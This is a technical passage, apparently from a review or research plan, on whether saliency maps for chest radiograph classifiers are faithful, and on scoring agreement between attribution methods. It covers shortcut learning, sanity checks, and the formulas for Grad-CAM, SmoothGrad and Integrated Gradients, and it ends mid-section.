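# Testing saliency maps for medical image classifiers against the judgement of radiologists

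## Shortcuts, saliency maps and the hypothesis to be tested

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores how much each region contributed to a classifier's output. Radiology software that looks for disease on a scan often displays one beside its result to show the clinician which part of the scan drove it. Different methods of computing these maps often give different maps for the same output on the same image. One hypothesis is that the maps diverge when the classifier relies on something that appears along with the disease rather than on the disease itself, and that clinicians are most likely to be misled by the software on those same images. If so, disagreement between the maps would be a warning of such errors.

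### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each finding on its list, such as pneumonia or a lung nodule. This number, called the logit, can take any value, and a fixed function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software flags the finding when the score is above it.

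How well the scores rank patients is a separate matter from how well the threshold works. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of pneumonias, it also flagged about three-quarters of the radiographs without pneumonia. Because only about 1% of the images showed the disease, more than 98% of the flags were false.

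Model confidence means how far the score lies from the threshold, or a similar measure that needs only the classifier's outputs. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses the margin, which is the logit of the finding minus the logit at the threshold. The margin is an imperfect guide because a network can be confident and wrong. But it takes almost no extra computation, so a warning sign built from saliency maps is worth the trouble only if it works better than the margin.

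### Why software shows a map

Developers compute a saliency map with an attribution method. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the image or an internal layer of the network, which is roughly how much the score would change if that part of the input changed slightly. Grad-CAM, the best known of these methods in radiology, works at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already shrunk the image to a coarse grid. In the networks of Zech and colleagues, an image of 224 by 224 pixels was reduced to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, or about five centimetres on an adult chest film.

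A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to the classifier, but not what in those parts mattered. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They take an explanation to be a statement about what the model does that someone can test on new images.

The main argument for showing maps anyway is that a clinician who sees the wrong area highlighted will distrust the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, adds that maps can help trace the source of an error and can keep clinicians from trusting or dismissing software entirely. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some practices already use maps as a quality check on AI readings of chest X-rays, but that researchers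 advise against relying on them for individual decisions. The display can also affect performance. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, five trainee radiologists reached their highest sensitivity when the software drew both an outline and a heatmap.

Regulation is a weaker motive than one might expect. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but a 2026 amendment postponed that duty to August 2028 for AI inside medical devices. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover these devices. US regulators have issued non-binding principles. Few researchers check the maps they publish. The same review cites a count of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, of which 179 included some kind of explanation and one formally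 measured its quality.

### The hospital and the chest drain

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A network learns whatever features lower its training error, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that networks tend to use simple features when several would work. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so test scores stay high. Errors appear when the model is used somewhere the shortcut is missing or means something else.

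Zech and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of shortcut learning with 158,323 chest radiographs from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. On the Mount Sinai images alone it reached 0.805, and on the NIH images alone 0.733. Most of its apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

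To test whether the difference in rates caused this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half from each hospital. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
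| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model performed about the same on images from inside and outside those hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, its performance improved on images from the training hospitals, while its results in Indiana were lower in every set with unequal rates. The Indiana figures are rough because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern holds in both directions and is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

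Later writers often cite this study for its heatmaps, which show a hot spot on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Those maps came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia model. They show that the token reveals the hospital, while the evidence that pneumonia models exploit such information is in the table. The hospital could also be identified without the token. On average, 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so a heatmap cannot trace this shortcut to a single location.

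The other case concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it by pushing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH images. Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 looked respectable, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

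The model does worse on patients without a drain, and mistakes matter most there because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas patients with a drain are already being treated. Zech and colleagues had warned that, in an emergency department, such a model might clear patients because they had no tube yet. The gap in AUROC does not by itself prove that the network relied on the tube, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains. The network may still have done so, since a tube is far more conspicuous than a thin rim of air.

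Later papers have added to the list of known shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) names scanner type, text markers and surgical skin markings besides drains, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* documents shortcut use in COVID-19 classifiers. The problem persists in newer models. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest radiographs without findings. Every classifier they tested, including two large foundation models, changed its scores for other diseases too. Some of that change may be legitimate, since radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images where none had been requested.

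### When a shortcut lies beside the disease

Reliance on the metal token is easier to spot in a heatmap than reliance on the chest drain. The token sits in the corner of the film, where pneumonia never appears, so heat there is plainly wrong. Doctors insert a drain after finding a pneumothorax, and it ends in the space where the air collects. If a radiograph shows both a drain and a rim of air, either could account for a high score, and a warm patch five centimetres wide may cover both.

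The drain is therefore an ambiguous shortcut feature, meaning a shortcut that occurs together with, or overlaps, real signs of disease, so that either could explain the output. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of this problem. An artefact can cover the same pixels as the disease, so masking it may also remove real evidence. The two can also be entangled inside the network, as when a skin cancer model represents the colours of a lesion and the patient's skin tone in the same internal features.

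### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how correctly it reports what the model used, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a clinician would look at. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a thought experiment. Suppose every radiograph with a fracture in a dataset carries the marker "R", every one without a fracture carries "L", and a network learns to read only the letters. One attribution method highlights only the letter. Its map is faithful but implausible, and a radiologist would think it absurd. Another method highlights random parts of the bones. Its map is plausible but unfaithful, yet it would score higher on a test of how often each map touches the fracture.

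An implausible map is useful because anyone can see that something is wrong, whereas a plausible but unfaithful map looks just like one from a sound model. Maps can also fail to reflect a model's behaviour in real products. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs so that the AUROC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps did not change. Experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

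### The two links

If a single map can be wrong without looking wrong, an obvious next step is to compare several. Maps often conflict. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had met such conflicts in their daily work. An agreement score measures how similar the maps from different attribution methods are for one output on one image. The hypothesis consists of two claims about images with a low score.

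**The first link in the hypothesis is that low agreement between gradient-based maps marks cases where the model relies on an ambiguous shortcut feature.** When one isolated feature drives the output, every sound method should highlight it. But when a drain and a rim of air could each account for the score, methods with different rules for assigning credit may divide it differently between the two.

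There are already reasons to doubt this. Attribution methods compute different quantities, so they will disagree somewhat whatever the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats disagreement as informative only between methods that share settings such as the reference input. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) found very low agreement on the examples that text classifiers learned most easily, where one would not expect problems. Methods can also agree on a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues show a radiograph with a false positive for pneumothorax on which maps from four methods all highlight the chest tube. The image contained no pneumothorax to compete with the tube, so it does not contradict link 1, but it does show that high agreement does not guarantee safety.

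**Link 2: low agreement marks cases where readers are misled.** A reader is a clinician who interprets images in a study. A reading is misled if it was correct without AI help but became wrong after the reader saw the AI output. Computations on maps cannot establish Link 2 because it is a claim about people.

Either link can hold without the other. Low agreement might perfectly identify reliance on drains, while radiologists recognise the drains and ignore the software's output. Or low agreement might pick out faint or cluttered images, where radiologists are unsure and a wrong suggestion could sway them whether or not the model used a shortcut.

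The tests follow in this order:

1. Choose gradient-based methods and check that their maps change when the model does.
2. Define an agreement score and find out how much it depends on technical choices.
3. Compare the score on images where the model is known to rely on a shortcut and on images where it does not, which tests link 1.
4. Compare the maps with the regions that radiologists mark, which measures plausibility.
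5. Ask whether the agreement score predicts the model's errors any better than model confidence does.
6. Look at what wrong AI advice, with and without maps, did to readers in earlier studies.
7. Design a study in which clinicians read low-agreement and high-agreement cases with and without AI help, which tests link 2.
8. Analyse its results in a way that allows for reader variability, meaning the differences between readers on the same image and between one reader's repeated readings of it.

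## Choosing attribution methods and checking that they reflect the model

An agreement score is only as reliable as the maps it compares. Two methods that both trace the outlines in an image will produce similar maps no matter what the classifier learned. A method whose maps change each time developers retrain the same network will disagree with the others for reasons unrelated to whether the classifier relies on chest drains. Researchers therefore need to know what each method computes and check its maps on the classifier they are studying.

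In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $S(x)$ is the logit for one finding.

### Gradients at the pixels

The plain gradient gives each pixel the value

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each pixel's value in the map is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The formula has no settings, but display choices affect how the map looks. Many programs show absolute values, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

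Plain gradient maps are noisy. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and followed the derivatives at one pixel along the way. The derivatives swung widely, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with random noise $g_j$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added:

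$$\hat{M}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_i(x + g_j).$$

The resulting map gives the logit's sensitivity to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies close to the original image. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, on photographs, and the best noise level varied from image to image. Noise of that size might hide a thin rim of air on a radiograph, so the noise level needs retesting.

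Averaging does not solve the separate problem of saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to $x$. A chest drain could disappear from a gradient map in the same way if it is already so conspicuous that making it slightly more so would not change the score.

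Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. In a linear model, where $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this product is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. In a neural network it is only an approximation. The method has pixel resolution and no settings of its own, but it depends on how the software encodes brightness, because a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. Air is dark on a radiograph, so if black is 0, a pneumothorax will get almost no attribution however much the network relied on it. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, mid-grey tissue disappears from the map instead.

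### Integrating from a reference image

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by comparing the image with a reference image $x'$, also known as the baseline. It moves from the reference to the image in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

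For the function that goes flat, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the change in $x$ is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixels add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, the difference between the scores of the input and the reference. This property is called completeness.

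Integrated gradients requires choosing a reference image and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for the attributions to sum to within 5% of the difference between the model's scores for the image and the reference, and they advise developers to check this sum. The reference is harder to choose. A black image is common, but any pixel that is black in both images then gets no credit, so the map can miss air that the classifier relies on.

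Expected gradients replaces the single reference with many, drawn at random from the training data $D$. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

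To compute expected gradients, the program repeatedly picks a reference image and a random point on the line towards it, and computes the gradient there. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for the maps they published. The values add up to the image's score minus the average score of the references, so the map shows why this scan scored differently from a typical one. Authors should report which scans they count as typical. In tests on synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10.

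These formulas show what happens when a drain and a rim of air could each account for a score. Suppose that $S = \min(1, d + a)$, where $d$ is 1 if the network detects a drain and $a$ is 1 if it detects air, and that both are present. The plain gradient is zero for both, because the score is already at its maximum. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of 0, gives each of them ½. The two maps disagree, as link 1 predicts for an ambiguous shortcut feature. But they also disagree on the one-variable function above, which has no second feature to share the credit. A disagreement between these two methods is therefore evidence of saturation, which can occur with or without an ambiguous shortcut.

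Methods can also split credit differently when both features are needed to raise the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to $x_1$, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features on, assigns ½ to each. The researchers call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

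### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

For Grad-CAM, let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in the grid cell at row $u$ and column $v$ of the last convolutional layer, and let $Z$ be the number of cells. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each feature map a weight by averaging its gradients over the grid, then add up the weighted maps and set negative cells to zero:

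$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Bigr).$$

The map shows which cells hold features that raise the score. It has the same resolution as the layer, which was 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7 by 7 in those of Zech and colleagues. Software then enlarges the grid to fit the image, so the smooth contours of the displayed heatmap add no information. The main setting is the choice of layer, and when Selvaraju and colleagues moved to earlier layers, the maps became less specific to the class. Setting negative cells to zero hides any evidence against the finding.

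For many networks Grad-CAM is more than an approximation. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are common in chest radiograph research, finish by averaging each feature map over the whole grid (global average pooling) and applying a linear layer with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$:

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}.$$

The derivative of $S$ with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k/Z$. It is the same in every cell, so averaging over the grid leaves it unchanged and $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$. Before negative cells become zero, the map is

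$$L_{uv} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \sum_{u,v} L_{uv} = S - b.$$

Apart from the constant factor $1/Z$, this is the class activation map, an older method that works only for networks of this type. The cells add up to the logit minus a constant, so each cell gives the contribution of its location to the class score.

That guarantee disappears once the software removes negative cells or rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so a careful study should store the signed map as well. It also applies only to the last grid, not to the pixels. The features in one cell draw on a much larger area of the image than the patch beneath it, so a cell next to a drain may hold information about the drain.

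### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. In the original design, the network computes the score from an additional class token rather than from an average over the patches.

Methods that use the gradient at the pixels need no new formula for transformers. Grad-CAM has to be adapted, which researchers do by arranging the patch tokens back into a grid and treating them as feature maps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that the final grid is useless for this in the original transformer design, because the score depends only on the class token and the patch tokens receive no gradient. They use the grid at the start of the last block instead. An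 attention step then lies between the grid and the score, and the cells no longer add up to the logit. The cells do add up to the logit in transformers that average their final grid and apply a linear layer.

Grad-CAM does worse than chance on some model designs. Nishankar and colleagues measured how often the hottest point of a map fell inside a box around the object in a photograph, which a random point does 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 98% on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less compute than the standard one and spreads information evenly over the grid.

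Attention rollout and AttnLRP exist only for transformers. Rollout follows the attention weights from layer to layer. If $A_l$ is the matrix of weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, it computes $R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)R_{l-1}$ and reads the map from the row for the class token. The formula does not contain the score $S$, so a radiograph gets the same map for pneumonia as for pneumothorax, and rollout cannot explain why one particular finding scored high. AttnLRP passes the score backwards through the network, using fixed rules to divide it at each step. Its hottest point fell in the box 83% of the time on the standard transformer, against 64% for rollout, but its published rules covered only one of the seven transformers in the benchmark.

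### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

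The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each step on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, failed for the same reason. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model. Grad-CAM's pass was not entirely clear, because by one measure of structural similarity its maps on a large photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

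When the network's layers were randomised from the top down, the results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image appears in the map even when the gradient is noise. Two such methods can therefore agree closely on a network that has learned nothing. Running the agreement score on a randomised copy of the classifier shows how much of the agreement comes from the image alone.

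*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test with evidence that its outcome depends on the images as well as the method. In its experiments, one network was trained to label the first of two objects in a picture, and another was trained to label the second. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and so passed. This version is closer to the problem of the drain and the air because it checks whether the map moves when the label depends on the other object. It would be a sensible addition to the original test, although a method that passes with separate objects may still fail when they overlap.

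### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test to radiology. They trained and tested classifiers on datasets of 10,675 radiographs for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They judged eight saliency methods by four criteria, and none met all four. The criteria were the maps' overlap with marked areas of disease, their response to randomised weights, their similarity between two separately trained copies of one network, and their similarity between networks of different architecture.

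To pass the randomisation test, the map from the random network had to resemble the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen images resemble each other. To pass the comparisons between trained networks, the maps' similarity had to exceed 0.5 on an index where 1 means identical. The table lists results for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia.

| Method | Randomised weights | Retrained network | Different architecture |
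|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated Gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
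| Guided Grad-CAM | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |

Every method scored worse on overlap than a network trained to find the disease area directly. Only XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients over whole regions, scored better than a mask that was the same for every patient.

XRAI also had the highest similarity between retrained networks, at 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, yet it failed the randomisation test on both. These results are consistent, because a map that depends mostly on the image and barely on the weights will change little when the network is retrained. Repeatability therefore counts in a method's favour only if the method also passes the randomisation test.

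Guided Backpropagation passed the test of Arun and colleagues after failing in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. Both groups tested an Inception v3 network, but on different images, and only Arun and colleagues set a numerical threshold. A method passes that threshold more easily if its maps look much the same for every patient, because two maps picked at random are then already similar. With the same architecture, the plain gradient failed on one disease and passed on the other. A method that passed in a published study therefore still needs to be tested on the classifier being evaluated.

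### Retraining the model

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually reach about the same accuracy. If their maps differ greatly, an agreement score for one network may reflect that training run more than the patient. Arun and colleagues found that the similarity between such maps was as low as 0.18 for SmoothGrad on pneumothorax, compared with 0.98 for two separately trained networks that outline the disease.

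The problem also occurs with electrocardiograms. *Signal or noise?* (2026) reports tests of 12 attribution methods on 873,710 electrocardiograms, using classifiers with an AUROC above 0.95. For most methods, the average correlation between maps from retrained networks was between 0.41 and 0.65. Some methods also produced maps that were still partly correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised the networks' weights.

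Low repeatability may reflect a real difference between the networks rather than a fault in the method. If one network has learned to use the drain and the other the edge of the lung, faithful maps should differ. Researchers can test this by erasing the drain and comparing how each network's logit changes. If both logits fall by the same amount but the maps do not match, the method is suspect.

Repeatability also depends on the combination of network and method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes, each with an AUROC above 0.99. They compared maps from early and late in training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, InceptionV3 had the most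 stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap, at 0.69 against 0.64. For COVID-19 cases in InceptionV3, the overlap was 0.72 with one method and 0.40 with the other. The study compared two stages of a single training run, so it does not show how much the maps would differ between fully retrained networks.

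### Small changes to the image

If a small alteration to an image changes the model's output, the saliency map should change too; otherwise it should stay much the same. Zhang and colleagues, whose altered radiographs fooled a commercial prototype's saliency maps, measured this with prediction-saliency correlation, the correlation between changes in the map and changes in the output. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. They tested seven common methods on 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain scans.

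On the radiographs, the best score for sensitivity (whether the map changed when the output did) was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. The best score for robustness (whether the map held steady when the output did) was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.25, which is consistent with no relationship at all. The low success rate at spotting altered images came from only two radiologists, who looked at 270 pairs, but it suggests that a clinician would see no sign that the map no longer matched the output.

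Many benchmarks measure only whether the map stays the same when the image changes slightly, which rewards methods whose maps don't depend on the model. In the tests of Nishankar and colleagues, attention rollout was the most stable method on the standard transformer, although its hottest point fell on the object hardly more often than a random point would. A method that returned the same picture of a lung for every image would be even more stable. Any test of small changes should record the logit along with the map, and count a stable map as a success only where the logit was stable too.

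### Rankings change with the network and the dataset

Recent results suggest that one benchmark cannot identify the best attribution methods for everyone. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks using 1,000 photographs, and ranked the methods on each network by how often the hottest point of the saliency map fell on the object. The average correlation between the rankings on two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

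In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Their benchmark included medical images. The table shows how six of the methods ranked overall across six measures of quality.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
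| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score drops, so it needs no gradients. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank varied with the type of image, from 2.7 on photographs to 7.8 on CT scans.

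Kowsar and colleagues left out the two chest radiograph datasets in their collection because the results on them were unstable, and they scored only images that the model had classified correctly. Their rankings therefore cannot be used to choose a method for a chest radiograph classifier, especially for studying errors that could mislead a radiologist.

### Choosing three or four methods

The hypothesis needs methods that reflect the model and differ in how they assign credit. For a convolutional network, a reasonable starting set is SmoothGrad, expected gradients and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity close to the image, expected gradients divides up the difference from other scans, and Grad-CAM lays out the score on the last grid. On a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP could be a fourth. Occlusion is a useful comparison outside the score, since link 1 concerns gradient-based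 maps. Each candidate stays in only if, on the actual classifier,

- its signed map changes when the weights are random;
- its maps from several retrained networks resemble each other more than maps of different patients do;
- its map follows the logit when the image changes slightly.

SmoothGrad did badly on some of these tests in the study by Arun and colleagues, so a set of three methods may shrink to two. In that case, it is better to look for a replacement than to relax the tests. All methods should explain the same logit, use the same image preparation and, where they need a reference, take it from the same set of scans. Otherwise, a difference in settings can be mistaken for a disagreement about what evidence the model used.

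Another risk is including the same method twice under two names. In a linear model, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference equals input times gradient, so the methods in each pair differ only to the extent that the network is nonlinear. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation also reduce to input times gradient in some common networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the image and the reference are close. In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, multiplying each activation in the last grid by its own gradient gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

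A duplicate method raises the average similarity without adding evidence. Suppose three methods have a similarity of 0.3 in every pair. Adding an exact copy of one raises the average from 0.3 to 0.42, because one of the six pairs now has a similarity of 1. A second copy of the same method raises it to 0.51. Copies also make disagreement harder to detect. If the three original methods stop agreeing altogether on some image, their average falls to 0, but with one copy in the set it falls only to 0.17. Before fixing the set, researchers should compute the similarity of every pair of methods on a few hundred ordinary scans, and drop one method from any pair whose maps are nearly always alike.

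## Measuring how far saliency maps agree

Once researchers have chosen three or four methods, they need a rule for scoring how closely the maps of one image agree. They use several different rules, which can rank the same images quite differently.

### From several maps to one number

For one image and one finding, the procedure is:

1. Compute every map for the same logit.
2. Bring the maps to the same grid.
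3. Decide what to do with negative values.
4. Compare each pair of maps with a similarity measure $s$.
5. Average the results over all pairs.

With $m$ methods and maps $M_1, \dots, M_m$, the agreement score is

$$A(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b} s\bigl(M_a(x), M_b(x)\bigr).$$

The choice of which logit to explain needs care when a finding combines two of the network's outputs. Chapagai and colleagues count a lesion as present if the score for either a mass or a nodule is above its threshold, and they explain whichever output exceeds its threshold by more. Every method in an agreement score would have to explain that same output.

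The maps differ greatly in resolution. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Grad-CAM map may have 49 values and an expected gradients map has 50,176. Enlarging the small map only produces about a thousand near-copies of each value, so it is safer to average the large map down. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, average the absolute values within square patches. Without absolute values, a patch with values of +5 and −5 would average to 0. But one cell of a 7 by 7 grid can hold both a drain and a rim of air, and two methods that divide the credit between them differently will seem to agree. Researchers can compute a second score on a finer grid, using only the pixel-level methods.

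Negative values mean different things in different maps. Suppose a network gives a higher pneumothorax score the darker the air looks. Brightening a pixel there lowers the score, so SmoothGrad gives it a negative value. Expected gradients multiplies that negative gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference scans. The air is darker than in those scans, so the difference is also negative and the product is positive. If the maps keep their signs, the two methods seem to disagree about a pixel that both mark as important.

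Comparing magnitudes avoids this problem, but it mixes evidence for the finding with evidence against it. It also makes the outline of the image reappear in some maps, as Adebayo and colleagues found with randomised networks. Chapagai and colleagues kept only positive values. A reasonable compromise is to use magnitudes for the main score and add a signed comparison between expected gradients and the signed class activation map. A positive value in either of these maps means a contribution to the finding.

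The average over pairs can hide large differences between them. Three methods with pairwise similarities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 get the same score as three with 1, 0.1 and 0.1, although in the second case two methods agree perfectly and the third agrees little with either. Studies should report the similarity of each pair as well as the average.

### Four similarity measures

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the value of each cell with its rank, from hottest to coolest, and measures how well the two sets of ranks match. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, there are $n$ cells and no ties, then

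$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

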